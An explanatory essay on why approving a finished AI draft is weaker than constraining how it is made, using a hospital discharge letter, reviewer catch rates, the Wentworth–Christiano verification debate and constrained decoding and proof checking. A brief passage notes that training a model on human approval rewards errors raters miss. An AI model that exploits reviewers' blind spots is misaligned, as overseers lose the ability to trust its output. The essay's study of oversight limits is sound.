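# Human review of AI-generated work: why checking a finished draft is weaker than constraining how it is made, and which errors reviewers miss

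## What is the difference between reviewing a draft and constraining how it is made?

Human review of AI-generated work means having a person inspect something an AI system has produced, such as a letter, report, legal filing or piece of software, and approve, correct or reject it before anyone relies on it. It is a common safeguard against the mistakes these systems make. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) notes that the European Union's AI Act treats human oversight as a primary way to reduce risk. Engineers can also restrict the process that produces the work, so that some mistakes cannot get into it. An organisation can use both protections, but a reviewer's signature does not show whether they spent ten minutes checking the work or did not check it at all.

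### One letter, two ways to make it

When a patient goes home from hospital, a doctor there sends the family doctor a discharge letter, also called a discharge summary. It usually contains the patient's details, diagnoses, an account of the stay, medications, allergies and test results (Carenzo, Goldsmith and colleagues, 2026, *Real-World Implementation of Large Language Models for Writing Clinical Discharge Summaries*). One doctor often has to compile it, although many people treated the patient and about 80% of the electronic record is free text.

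Suppose a man of 71 has spent five days in hospital with pneumonia. According to his discharge letter, he should take amoxicillin, 500 mg three times a day, until 14 March. The letter also states that the ward stopped ramipril, his blood-pressure tablet, because his kidney function had dropped, and that his family doctor should test his kidneys in a week and order a chest X-ray in six weeks. A wrong dose or a missed blood test could hurt him.

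Hospitals want help with letters like this because they take time to write. In a small trial in Cardiff, critical care clinicians who used an AI drafting tool spent 54% less time on discharge letters, according to Nation.Cymru's *AI cuts time spent writing clinic letters by 70%* (2026).

One way to get that help is to let a language model read the notes and write freely, then have a doctor approve the result. The university hospital in Groningen does this for the central part of the letter, the account of the stay. *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries* (Mehri, Nadalini and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool inside the hospital's record system that passes the patient's notes, in date order, to OpenAI's GPT-4o. Blood results and scans reach the model only if somebody mentioned them in a note. In routine use, the draft opens as editable text, and clinicians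 must review and edit it.

The other way is to have an ordinary program fill in most of the letter from the patient record and leave only the rest to the model. Ganzinger, Kunz and colleagues (2025), in *Automated generation of discharge summaries*, tried something close to this with the records of 25 pancreatic surgery patients in Heidelberg. They instructed the model to write two passages of prose, the medical history and the course of treatment, and to leave out the diagnosis, therapy, histology, procedure and medication sections, because an automatic process would supply them. Fixed rules also determined which facts the model received. For example, a laboratory value was included only if it was outside the normal range.

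Some work can be moved from the model to the program. The model got the patient's age wrong in a third of the Heidelberg letters, sometimes by several years, although it had the date of birth. Ganzinger and colleagues propose calculating the age beforehand. If a program calculates and prints the age, an error can come only from a wrong date in the record or a bug in the program, and a doctor no longer has to check the model's arithmetic.

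A model can write good medical prose and still fail at a subtraction because of how it produces text. It works one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, computing from the text so far how likely each possible next token is, picking one, adding it and repeating. Training fits those probabilities to a huge body of existing text. This works well for spelling and grammar, which follow patterns, but badly for isolated facts, which don't. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues calculate in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that if a fifth of the birthdays in the training text occur there only once, a model that has completed only this first stage of training should get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong. The wrong answers are written as fluently as the right ones. *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025) explains that an early mistake also becomes part of the text the model uses to predict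 everything after it.

### The vocabulary

In *review*, a person inspects a finished piece of work and then approves, corrects or rejects it. *Constrained generation* produces the work through a process whose rules exclude some kinds of error at each step. The simplest example is a template filled from a database. Programmers use stricter constraints, such as a grammar that permits only well-formed output, or a type system, a set of rules in a programming language that prevents errors like adding a date to a name. The strictest example is a proof checker, a program that accepts a mathematical argument only if every step follows.

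Both approaches need a *specification*, a statement of what the work must satisfy. Carenzo and colleagues, working at a group of London hospitals, designed their system to follow the discharge-summary standard of England's National Health Service. Such a standard can require a section on allergies, but it doesn't list the allergies of the man with pneumonia or determine whether his cough should be mentioned.

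*Supporting evidence* is material delivered with the work that makes a claim in it easy to check, such as the line from the drug chart next to the dose, or the calculation next to the total. Its main benefit is saving the reviewer time. The doctors in the London study took about ten minutes to evaluate each letter, and Carenzo and colleagues suggest that a tool that showed the source of the information would shorten this.

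A reviewer's performance can be measured by the *catch rate*, the share of real errors the reviewer notices, and the *false-alarm rate*, the share of correct items the reviewer wrongly flags. Both are needed, because a reviewer who flagged everything would catch every error but also reject all the correct work. Catch rates can also differ widely between types of error, so a single overall rate can be misleading. *Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026) describes a trial at a children's emergency department in which doctors removed 18 of 22 unsupported additions but caught only 6 of 22 wrongly expanded abbreviations.

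*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output and discount evidence against it. Suppose the draft for the man with pneumonia lists ramipril among his current tablets. The doctor remembers stopping it, but she accepts the draft and concludes that a colleague must have started it again.

*Missing content* is something the work should contain but doesn't. If the draft never mentions the kidney test, every sentence in it may still be true. Such omissions are common in machine-written medical summaries. Kornblith (2025), in *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, reports that among summaries of 100 emergency visits by GPT-4, now an old model, 10% contained inaccuracies, 42% contained invented information and 47% left out something clinically relevant. Newer systems do better but still have this weakness. In Groningen, clinicians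 scored 292 pairs of letters without knowing which ones the model had written. They rated the model's unedited text about as correct as the doctors' but less complete, with median completeness scores of 4.5 and 5 out of 5, respectively. In a later trial in daily hospital work, doctors used the machine's text in their final note in 57% of 384 discharges, and missing details remained the main concern, according to epocrates' *AI hospital summaries used safely, cut physician burnout* (2026).

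### What the "human in the loop" does

Defenders of letting an AI write freely and then having a human approve the draft often say that this keeps a "human in the loop". *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* traces the phrase to aviation, where the human prevents harm; to autonomous weapons, where the human authorises an action; and to machine learning, where the human supplies feedback for further training. In a hospital, it can refer to at least four different jobs.

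A doctor who *edits* the letter writes part of it, while one who *approves* it decides only whether it may go out. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, compare a required approval to a gate, because nothing leaves without it, and contrast it with a switch, which a person may use to stop a process that otherwise runs by itself. If the letter goes out at five o'clock unless somebody objects, the doctor has a switch. When the doctor is too busy to read the letter, it goes out unread, whereas a gate would hold it until the doctor approved it.

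Someone who *audits* compares a sample of letters, perhaps fifty a month, with the records. This comes too late for letters already sent, but it can reveal that the system keeps making the same mistake, which a doctor who sees three drafts a day may never notice. The hospital can then change the system. *Towards Requirements Engineering for GenAI-Enabled Software* (2025) likewise separates approval from monitoring and auditing, and gives the Reviewer and the Auditor distinct roles.

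The last job is to *carry responsibility*. Carenzo and colleagues asked their doctors whether they would be willing to sign their name to the summary. A signature gives the signer a reason to check and gives an injured patient somebody to hold to account, but it does not find errors. In *Catching AI's mistakes is a mental burden* (2026), the cognitive engineer Karen Feigh takes up a problem that David Woods described in 1985, in which the automation has the authority in practice while the human remains responsible. A doctor who signs forty drafts in an afternoon is in roughly that position.

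One person can hold several of these jobs at once. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) treats them as roles and gives the example of a radiologist who uses a diagnostic system, overrides its wrong outputs and reports the pattern of errors to others. The problem arises when an organisation cites one job as proof that somebody is doing another. Baum and Laux say that a person who must click "approve" on every decision, and does so without judging, is not an overseer. Their definition requires someone who is prepared to monitor the process and in a position to intervene, so that the risk falls substantially.

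Baum and Laux also describe a less familiar form of human control, in which a person sets limits before the system runs, watches how it behaves, and revises the limits. This person asks whether the range of permitted decisions is narrow enough, whereas reviewers and auditors ask whether a given decision was acceptable. The people who decided which laboratory values would enter the Heidelberg letters were doing this sort of work. Constrained generation therefore still relies on human judgement, but some of it is exercised earlier, when one decision applies to every letter and a bad decision spoils them all.

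### The constraints on a person who writes

A doctor who writes the letter herself also works under constraints, although nobody programmed them. She cannot finish the sentence about amoxicillin without recalling the dose or looking it up. When she reaches the follow-up section, she has to consider what should happen next, and seeing the section empty may remind her of the kidney test. An approver reads the same sentences already complete, so she can find them plausible and move on without anyone having decided what the dose should be.

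Feigh makes the related point that people who create something generally know when it is done, while people who verify it do not, because they cannot tell in advance whether it contains an error, what the error would look like, or where it would be. Ganzinger and colleagues seem to have had the value of writing in mind. They intended their draft as text for doctors to revise while reflecting on the patient's treatment, not as a letter that could be sent without review.

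Writing a document forces decisions that protect against errors, but evidently not against all of them. Doctors take shortcuts too, and in Heidelberg they had often copied the histology section of their letters word for word from existing documents. Imperial College London's *Could AI improve discharge summaries* describes a study of 1,294 hospital stays in which twelve doctors judged summaries without knowing whether a clinician or an AI had written them. They approved 92% of the AI-generated summaries with only minor changes, against 70% of those by clinicians. The doctors may have missed errors, so the 92% does not show that nearly all the AI drafts were sound, and some did contain incorrect information. But the same doctors judged both kinds, so missed errors are unlikely to explain the 22-point difference unless fluent prose itself wins approval.

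A doctor who approves a finished letter can add knowledge that never reached the record. Carenzo and colleagues report that for three of the nine letters in their final test, the doctors said they would need to consult the treating team because the notes were insufficient. They also cite earlier work by Ando and colleagues, who found that 39% of the information in discharge summaries came from outside the electronic record, up to 11% of it from the clinician's memory. If she notices the gap, a doctor who was on the ward can fill in details from a telephone call that nobody wrote down, which a template can't do. An approver can also hold back a letter that is plainly bad. But her approval can't supply a decision she never made, and she removes only the errors she sees, so the number left depends on how many the draft contained and what share she misses.

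## Is it easier to check an answer than to produce one?

Hospitals that have a doctor approve an AI-generated draft are relying on the common intuition that judging work takes less time and skill than producing it. Checking is much easier than producing for some tasks but not for others, and a letter like the one for the man with pneumonia involves both kinds.

### Sudoku, factoring, and P and NP

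To solve a sudoku puzzle, you fill in a partly completed nine-by-nine grid so that every row, column and three-by-three box contains each digit from 1 to 9 once. This can take an hour of trying digits and backing out of dead ends. To check a finished grid, you confirm that each of the 27 rows, columns and boxes contains all nine digits and that the original digits are unchanged. This takes a few minutes and doesn't require any skill at solving sudoku.

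Factoring a number, which means finding smaller whole numbers that multiply to give it, is similar. Most people would have to try one divisor after another to find two numbers whose product is 8,633. But if somebody suggests 89 and 97, they can check the answer with one multiplication.

Computer scientists describe this gap with two classes of problem. P contains the problems that a computer can solve quickly, and NP contains those for which it can quickly check a proposed solution. "Quickly" means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length, such as its square. If the steps grow with the square, doubling the length quadruples the work, whereas in a search through every combination, a single extra digit can multiply the work by ten. Strictly, both classes consist of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a sudoku grid of any size has a solution. A question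 belongs to NP if, whenever the answer is yes, there is a short piece of evidence that a computer can check quickly, such as the completed sudoku grid.

Every problem in P is also in NP, because a checker who can solve the problem quickly can ignore the evidence and solve it herself. Whether every problem in NP is also in P is the most famous open question in computer science. Most researchers believe the two classes differ, but according to Maier (2026), in *117 Agents, 457 Checked Lemmas and No Answer Yet*, nobody has proved it since the question was first posed in 1971. If the classes do differ, some problems have answers that are quick to check but that no method can find quickly.

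### Which everyday tasks are easy to check?

The AI researcher Jason Wei calls this gap the asymmetry of verification and finds it far outside mathematics. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, Wei (2025) notes that a team of engineers needs years to write the code behind a website like Instagram, but a layperson can quickly see whether the site works. This example is less clear-cut than sudoku, because a layperson can see that her photographs load but not whether a stranger can read her private messages.

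Wei also lists tasks where checking an answer takes as much work as producing one, or more. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them. Fact-checking every statement in an essay may take longer than writing the essay. Proposing a diet of bison and broccoli takes a few seconds, but finding out whether it benefits people would take years.

Preparation can make checking easier. An answer key makes a mathematics competition trivial to mark, and a good set of tests lets a programmer check code without reading it. Preparation sometimes helps only partly. If the task is to name a Dutch footballer, a list of famous ones helps the checker, but a player who isn't on it may still be Dutch.

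Wei also proposes a "verifier's law" that the easier it is to check the results of a task, the easier it is to train an AI to do the task. Training works best when a computer can score many attempts quickly and reliably. If he is right, models will tend to be weakest at the tasks that are hardest to review.

*LLM’s Verification Problem* (2026) sorts common uses of language models by how easy their output is to check. A programmer can run code to see whether it works, a calculator or proof checker can test mathematics, and a click shows whether a web link is real (though not whether the page supports the claim). But to check a translation properly, the reviewer has to translate the passage. Similarly, if a model copies one number from a table in each of a million PDFs, checking any of those numbers requires someone to repeat the model's work by opening the PDF, finding the table and reading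 the number.

Some parts of a discharge letter are easier to check than to write, but others are not. A doctor can compare the dose of amoxicillin with the drug chart in seconds. To judge whether three sentences fairly sum up five days in hospital, she has to know what happened during them. If she wasn't there, she has to read the notes, which is much of the work of writing the summary.

### Wentworth's objection

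John Wentworth, a researcher in AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want), thinks the mathematical examples have misled people. Wentworth (2022) points out in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* that NP is defined as the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check. So the belief that P and NP differ supports only the conclusion that checking is easier than producing among problems where checking is easy.

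His counterexample is about programs that halt, meaning they eventually stop instead of running forever. Writing one is trivial, since a program that prints "hello" and stops will do. But no method can decide, for every possible program, whether it halts.

Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can always determine correctly whether another program will halt on a given input. A modern version of the proof starts by supposing that such a program, H, exists. A programmer could then use H to build another program, D, which takes the text of any program and uses H to find out whether that program would halt if it received its own text as input. D then runs for ever if H's answer is "halts", and halts if H's answer is "runs for ever". If D is given its own text, it must therefore run for ever if it halts, and halt if it runs for ever. This is a contradiction, so H cannot exist.

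Several readers objected that Wentworth was comparing unequal jobs, because his writer has to produce one program of her own choosing, while his checker has to handle any program. One reader noted that the simplest programs that halt are also simple to check, because a program with no loops and no calls to itself has to stop. Wentworth, however, sees this inequality as the source of the difficulty. The checker's method must work for any input, and he expects trouble mainly when an adversary, perhaps only an implicit one, chooses inputs that will fool her.

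Reviewers of AI drafts are partly in this position. They don't choose the drafts, but an ordinary language model writing a discharge letter isn't trying to deceive anyone. A milder pressure could still exist if developers train the model on people's approval, because that training rewards whatever raters accept, including errors they miss.

### Christiano's defence of checking

Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, answered Wentworth in the comments. He thinks most people's intuition that checking is easier comes from everyday life, not from P and NP. He argues that reviewing a paper is easier than writing one, that investigators often catch a fraud with a tiny fraction of the effort that went into it, and that he can tell software is useful to him more easily than he could write it. Such cases are everywhere when people delegate work, so he considers them relevant to delegating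 work to AI.

Christiano compares the halting example to a pile of sand. Anyone can make a pile more than six inches tall by making it twelve inches tall. But to check whether a pile of 6.0000001 inches qualifies, a customer needs very precise instruments and a philosophical account of what "tall" means. Christiano grants that making a tall pile is easier than deciding such a borderline case, but he doesn't think this matters much, because the customer can say "could you make it taller?"

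The same goes for programs. If Christiano asks for a program that halts and gets one that searches for a contradiction in the standard axioms of arithmetic, he can't be certain that it will ever stop. But he can ask for another program without settling the question. A person who wants a program that halts will write one that obviously halts, and a customer can insist on the same.

Wentworth replied that the everyday examples, like the problems in NP, are selected for being easy to check. People outsource the jobs that are easy to check, so those are the jobs they think of. He also argued that reviewing a paper seems easy only because nobody expects the reviewer to find every problem. He suggested that almost nobody would feel competent to review if missing one meant a death sentence. He thinks fraud is easier to catch than to commit only if investigators are allowed to miss most of it, and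 that writing a secure program takes less work than showing that a given program has no holes.

Christiano answered that if errors in papers carried a death sentence, nobody would be competent to write papers either. He accepted that investigators have only a meaningful chance of catching fraud, but said that delegation to AI requires no more than that. He also agreed that verifying the security of arbitrary software is much harder than writing secure software, but people who write secure software can still delegate the parts they can check.

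Whether a meaningful chance of catching an error is good enough depends on what the checking is for. It can deter a person from fraud, because a person fears punishment. It may also be enough for an auditor, who has many chances to notice a recurring mistake. It protects the man with pneumonia much less. If his dose is wrong and his doctor has a 50% chance of noticing, he has a 50% chance of going home with that dose.

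Christiano's most important reply is that people checking work should get help finding its flaws. He thinks that where checking is hard, the reason is almost always that an attacker can hide a problem in one place, while the defender has to search everywhere. A security hole may be extremely hard to find, but if somebody correctly claims that there is one at a particular place, confirming it is usually easy. He expects people to use AI systems to find such problems.

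He challenged Wentworth to produce software with a vulnerability that is very hard to confirm even after someone has identified it. He had looked at some results of the Underhanded C Contest, in which programmers write innocent-looking code that secretly does something harmful, and found that laypeople could recognise the trick fairly quickly once someone explained it. Software also allows a final test that needs no understanding, because a person who claims to have found a hole can attack the system through it.

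Wentworth was unconvinced. He said that people would mostly fail to notice hard-to-confirm flaws even if they were common, so having seen few of them is weak evidence that they are rare. He added that juries are notoriously unreliable, which suggests that ordinary people often can't tell when one lawyer has correctly exposed an error in another's case. Another reader doubted this, since jurors may also go wrong when the court explains the criteria badly or when they ignore them. Christiano replied that researchers could look for flaws that are hard but possible to confirm, such as those that take an hour, ten hours or a hundred.

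Christiano's argument seems the stronger one for software, where a reviewer can prove a flaw exists by demonstrating it, for example by breaking into the system. His argument is weaker for work that can't be run. If a second doctor says that a summary gives a misleading picture of a patient's stay, the doctor has no equivalent way to prove it.

### Finding one flaw and showing that there are none

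Another commenter agreed that a specific problem is usually easy to confirm, but pointed out that it is much harder to verify that there are *no* problems. An AI could keep reporting faults and people could keep fixing them, without anyone ever having reason to trust that the work was now right.

One example is enough to prove that a letter contains an error, but no single example can prove that it contains none, because that would mean every statement in it is correct and nothing important is missing. Logicians describe this as the difference between "there exists" and "for all".

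Suppose the letter for the man with pneumonia makes 40 factual statements. If a pharmacist rings to say the dose is wrong, the doctor can confirm it by comparing one line of the letter with one line of the drug chart. To confirm that all the statements are right, she has to make 40 such comparisons. She then has to look for missing content, such as the kidney test, without a list of what the letter leaves out.

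NP has the same asymmetry. A completed grid shows that a sudoku has a solution. Showing that a puzzle has no solution requires ruling out every way of filling it in, and for large grids nobody knows of short evidence that would always do this. One of Wentworth's readers gave the example of a plan that might conceal a harmful message. Even if the plan is innocent, seeing it doesn't make that easy to verify.

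Mathematicians have encountered the difference too. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough to colour any map so that no neighbouring countries share a colour. His colleagues accepted it for eleven years, until Percy Heawood produced a map on which Kempe's method failed. As Christiano would predict, they could follow the error once they had Heawood's map, though they had missed it when they read the proof.

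A doctor who approves a letter is vouching that nothing in it is seriously wrong, which is a claim about everything in the letter. Her evidence is that she looked and found nothing. That is some evidence, so the commenter's loop of reporting and fixing is not useless, but how strong it is depends on the share of serious errors she catches.

In a hypothetical batch of 100 drafts, 20 contain one serious error each, and the reviewer never raises a false alarm. If she catches errors as often as the doctors at the children's emergency department caught unsupported additions, she stops about 16 of the 20 bad drafts and approves the other 4 along with the 80 good ones, so between 4% and 5% of the drafts she approves contain a serious error. If she catches them only as often as the doctors caught wrongly expanded abbreviations, she stops 5 or 6 bad drafts, and the share rises to about 15%. Both situations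 feel the same to her because she has found nothing wrong with any draft she approves.

### What the maker can hand over

One of Wentworth's readers offered semiprimes, the products of two primes, as a cleaner example than halting programs. A semiprime is easy to make but can be very hard to recognise.

To make 8,633, the number used earlier, someone picks the primes 89 and 97 and multiplies them. A reviewer who receives only the product can check whether it is a semiprime by dividing it by each prime in turn, starting from 2. The first 23 primes don't divide it evenly. The 24th, 89, gives 97, which is also prime. The reviewer has therefore done 24 divisions to check one multiplication.

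The difference becomes enormous with longer numbers. RSA-896 is a 270-digit number from a set of public challenges named after an encryption method that relies on the difficulty of factoring. Stephen Weis factored it on 19 September 2026 with the help of Anthropic's model Claude (Weis, 2026, *RSA-896*). The computation took ten days and about 30 GPU-years, the work of one graphics processor running for about 30 years (Eisele, 2026, *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?*).

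Weis printed the two factors, which have 135 digits each. Anyone can now multiply them on a computer in far less than a second. They can check the last three digits by hand. The factors end in 919 and 489, and 919 × 489 = 449,391, which ends in 391, as RSA-896 does. To be sure that RSA-896 is a semiprime, the checker must also know that both factors are prime, which a computer can test quickly.

Factoring is hard with the methods researchers have published, but nobody has proved that a fast method for ordinary computers is impossible. According to Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, the US National Security Agency urged an immediate move to new encryption in December 2026 after discoveries by AI companies, but its warning points to weaknesses in encryption based on elliptic curves, not in RSA, which is based on factoring.

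Someone who multiplies two primes already has the factors, so she can supply them as supporting evidence with no extra work. If she passes on only the product, the checker has to recover them by brute force. Similarly, when a hospital tool takes a dose from one line of the notes and shows the doctor only the finished sentence, the doctor has to search the notes for that line to check the dose.

Some of Wentworth's readers thought his halting example left out evidence in the same way. In their view, verifying means checking a proof, so whoever delivers a program should also deliver a proof that it halts. No general method can determine whether a program does what it should, but a computer can easily check a proof that it does by going through it step by step. The proof turns a "for all" claim about everything the program might do into one finite object to inspect. If the proof is too hard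 to follow, the checker can send it back together with the program.

Evidence only helps a reviewer check the claim it supports, though. The line from the drug chart shows that the dose is right, but not that the letter mentions every drug. No quoted passage can show that the doctor who wrote the notes remembered to order a blood test.

The maker knows where the answer came from, and she can also avoid difficult cases. A reader of one of Wentworth's later posts noted that someone producing work can stay within the part of a subject she understands well, while someone checking it has to deal with whatever arrives. A programmer who needs a program that halts can leave out any loop she isn't sure will end. The doctor can't choose her patient, but if she isn't sure why a colleague stopped the ramipril, she can look it up or write that the reason is unclear.

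Software designers use this freedom deliberately. HTML, the language of web pages, can contain harmful instructions, and it is hard to verify that a piece of HTML is harmless. One of Wentworth's commenters explained that most websites therefore don't let visitors post plain HTML. They offer a visual editor or something like Markdown, a much simpler notation for headings, links and bold type. This is constrained generation, because it limits visitors to a format in which designers can easily guarantee that posts are harmless.

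Christiano's "try again" gets some of the same benefit through review. A reviewer who sends back everything she can't follow pushes the maker towards work that is easy to check, though she will also send back some correct work. The policy works only if she notices when she can't tell whether the work is right. Another commenter on the later post pointed out that an unsure reviewer can reject the work or ask for an explanation, so the danger lies in work she is sure about and has misjudged. Fluent AI drafts are likely to lead to such misjudgements. A sentence that lists ramipril among the man's current tablets is clear, so a reviewer who returns only unclear work will let it through.

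### What mathematics settles and what it leaves open

Turing's result about halting is a theorem. It is also provable that checking an answer never has to be harder than solving the problem, because the checker can always solve it again. A doctor can check a draft letter by writing her own from the notes and comparing the two, but then the draft has saved her no time. The belief that P and NP differ is well supported but still unproven.

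Complexity theory describes how the number of steps grows as problems get longer, for a checker that follows its procedure exactly. It doesn't cover how often a doctor with ten minutes to check a plausible letter notices a wrong dose, or what share of ordinary work resembles sudoku more than fact-checking. Those are empirical questions, and Wentworth and Christiano argued about them from examples and experience, without measurements of reviewers.

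The dispute had widened by 2024. *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (Wentworth, 2024) traces most of Wentworth's differences with Christiano about AI to this disagreement. Wentworth guesses that Christiano considers verification generally easy and therefore expects delegation to work. He describes looking around his house at his keyboard, carpet, refrigerator and flip-flops. He expects that if he researched any of them in depth, he would usually find that it was bad in ways he hadn't noticed and would gladly have paid to avoid. Since buyers don't notice these flaws, manufacturers have little reason to fix them. Wentworth expects research that people delegate to AI to go wrong in the same way.

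Readers who sided with Christiano said that this misdescribed his claim, which is that verification is easier than generation. That can be true even if verification is hard. One said he didn't much care whether his refrigerator had hidden flaws, unless building a better one would be easier than noticing them. Another said they could tell that a water bottle was watertight without knowing how to make one.

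That correction is fair, but it gives up much of what a hospital needs. Delegation saves effort if checking is easier than writing, but it is safe for patients only if checking catches enough errors. A doctor can find approving letters far easier than writing them and still miss most of the errors. Wentworth makes a similar argument about dangerous AI systems. He says his argument doesn't require most properties of a system to be hard to verify, because a single one is enough to block the plan if people's survival depends on it.

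Wentworth also tried to describe choosing a refrigerator in terms of complexity theory. He can't write down a test that a refrigerator would pass if and only if it was the best one for him, so he counts the choice among the problems outside NP. A reader replied that the difficulty isn't a matter of computing power, because complexity theory deals with exactly stated problems and nobody has stated this one exactly. Wentworth lacks a specification, and so does anyone asked to check whether a letter is "a good account of the patient's stay". Nobody can check a letter against that phrase the way they can check a grid against the rules of sudoku, and writing a precise specification can be as much work as the task itself.

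One participant doubted that either checking or producing is easier in general, and said the balance shifts within a single job. He can review a colleague's finished code much faster than he could have written it, but he often can't tell whether it was the right feature to build without knowing the plan for the whole project. A few months later, he can usually tell from how people use the feature whether it was worth building. Similarly, a doctor can confirm a patient's amoxicillin dose on the day he goes home, but if nobody thought to test his kidneys, the first sign of the omission may be that they have got worse.

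## What does constrained generation guarantee, and where does it stop helping?

A hospital that can't count on doctors to notice every wrong dose can try to keep wrong doses out of its letters. Manufacturers adopted this idea long before language models existed. The American statistician W. Edwards Deming urged them to stop depending on mass inspection and to build quality into the product, since rejecting a bad part does nothing to prevent the next one. Shigeo Shingo, a Japanese industrial engineer, designed simple devices that prevent a particular mistake or make it obvious. At one factory, workers assembling a small switch sometimes forgot one of its two springs. Shingo had them lay two springs on a dish before starting each switch, so that a spring left on the dish at the end showed that the switch was missing one.

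Constrained generation does something similar for text and software. Shingo's dish revealed a forgotten spring but not a cracked one, and constraints on AI-generated work also stop only specific kinds of errors.

### Blocking forbidden words

In *constrained decoding*, a program tracks the text so far and, before the language model picks each token, works out which tokens could legally follow. It sets the probability of all other tokens to zero, so the model can't pick them. Programmers call the record of legal tokens a *mask*.

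*Correctness-Guaranteed Code Generation via Constrained Decoding* (2025) explains that for a simple pattern such as a date, the program can use a finite-state automaton, which tracks the current stage of the pattern and what may come next. A programming language needs a full grammar, because brackets can sit inside other brackets to any depth. Tokens also don't always match the units of a grammar, since one token may contain the end of a number and the start of a word. *Flexible and Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding* (2025) handles this by computing in advance which sequences of grammar units each token could belong to.

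Suppose the hospital requires every dose to consist of a number, a space and then "mg", "g" or "ml". The model has written "500" and a space. It gives "mg" a probability of 90%, "milligrams" 6%, "tablets" 3% and "g" 1%. The mask makes "milligrams" and "tablets" impossible. The software then divides the two remaining probabilities by their sum, 91%, so that they add up to 100%, giving "mg" 98.9% and "g" 1.1%. The model can still write a dose of 500 grams, which is a thousand times too high, and is now slightly more likely to do so.

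As *Decode-Time Grammars* (2026) explains, a grammar guarantees that any text the model completes will follow the grammar. It doesn't guarantee that the model will finish, or that what it writes will be correct.

In software, a grammar alone prevents few of the errors that matter. *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models* (2025) found that only 6% of the errors that stopped AI-generated programs from compiling (being translated into runnable form) were errors of grammar. Most of the rest broke the rules of the type system, so the paper extended the mask to types. Biagiola, Cesario and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation* that the software adds the model's proposed token to the program so far and checks whether the result could still be completed without type errors. If it could, the software keeps the token; otherwise, it discards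 the token and tries another.

This method more than halved compilation errors in the 2025 tests. But a program that adds two numbers when it should subtract them has no type errors, so the constraint does not prevent it.

### Filling in facts and calculating them

A template is stricter than a mask because the model doesn't write the constrained part. If a program copies the amoxicillin dose and the allergies from the patient's record into the letter, the model can't swap two digits or invent an allergy in those fields.

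The letter can still be wrong if the record is. If nobody updated the medication list when the ward stopped ramipril, the program will still list it as current. The template can also add an error. If nobody has asked the man about allergies, that field in the record is empty, and a badly designed template may print "no known allergies". A better one prints "allergies not recorded", which shows that a step was missed, as the spring left on the dish does.

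Ordinary code can also take over calculations, such as the patient's age in the Heidelberg letters. Suppose the man's seven-day course of amoxicillin began on 8 March. Counting the first day, it ends on 14 March. A language model might occasionally get this date wrong, with no obvious pattern, whereas a program will always get it right unless the programmer simply added seven to eight. In that case, every seven-day course in the hospital will run a day too long. That error affects more patients, but testing the program before use can reveal it, and an auditor is likely to notice it after a few letters.

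Sometimes the model still decides which calculation to run and supplies the numbers. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that a grammar can force a model to call a function in the right format but doesn't change which function it selects. If the model reads "five days" as "seven days" and passes seven to the program, the program will return the wrong date even though its arithmetic is correct.

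### What one letter gains

The effect of a template on a whole letter is easy to calculate under simple assumptions. Suppose a letter contains 20 facts, the model gets each one wrong 1% of the time, and the errors are independent. The chance that all 20 are right is 0.99^20, or about 81.8%, so about 18.2% of letters contain at least one wrong fact.

If each of a draft's 20 facts has a 1% chance of being wrong, a reviewer who corrects half the errors and adds none lowers that chance to 0.5%. If a program instead fills in 15 of the facts from the record without error, only the other five can go wrong.

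| How the hospital makes the letter | Letters with at least one wrong fact | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| The model writes all 20 facts | 18.2% | 1 − 0.99²⁰ |
| The model writes all 20, and a reviewer catches half the errors | 9.5% | 1 − 0.995²⁰ |
| A program fills in 15, and the model writes 5 | 4.9% | 1 − 0.99⁵ |
| A program fills in 15, and a reviewer catches half the errors in the other 5 | 2.5% | 1 − 0.995⁵ |

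The reviewer would have to catch about three quarters of all errors to match the template on her own. Using both is better than using either alone.

These figures depend on how often the record is wrong and whether errors cluster. If 0.2% of the facts in the record are wrong, the template leaves 7.7% of letters with an error, not 4.9%. If the record is wrong as often as the model, the template does not reduce errors. Errors may also cluster, for example because the model used another patient's notes. Fewer letters would then contain an error, but those letters would contain several.

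The assumption that the reviewer catches half of every kind of error is doubtful too. A program can most easily fill in facts such as doses and dates, which a doctor can also check quickly against the record. The five facts left to the model are probably harder to check. If she catches only a fifth of the errors in them, 3.9% of letters still go out with at least one error. But she now has five facts to check instead of 20, and if the extra time lets her catch four fifths of the errors, the figure falls to 1%. These percentages don't include missing content.

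### Accepting only what a proof checker passes

A mask blocks a bad token before it enters the text, whereas a proof checker lets an AI write anything and tests the result afterwards. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, defines a formal proof as one checked exhaustively down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. People could in theory do this by hand, but there are so many steps that they generally use a computer.

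The AI can therefore fail repeatedly without harming anyone, because the checker discards the failures. Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* describes how the company let Claude write proofs about its cryptography with little human involvement, since incorrect proofs wouldn't pass. The work also exposed a technical error in 30 pages of dense mathematics, where the company had claimed a stronger security property for one of its protocols than the protocol had.

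Software developers can use the same method on programs. They commonly look for crashes by *fuzzing*, which means using a tool to feed a program huge numbers of unusual inputs. If none of these causes a crash, the developers still don't know whether an untried input would. A proof can cover every possible input. According to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), such proofs used to take years of expert effort, which made them impractical for most projects.

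Anthropic and the company Theorem had Claude write formal proofs for 123 open-source software libraries. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) explains that the researchers automatically converted the libraries' existing fuzz tests into formal specifications. Claude then had to prove that no input of up to 64 megabytes would make the compiled program fail. The proofs came to about 180 million lines. Claude also found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including one in the widely used library libexpat that let certain inputs write past the end of the memory set aside for them. Turing's halting result didn't rule this out, because Claude had to prove something only about these particular programs, not about every possible one.

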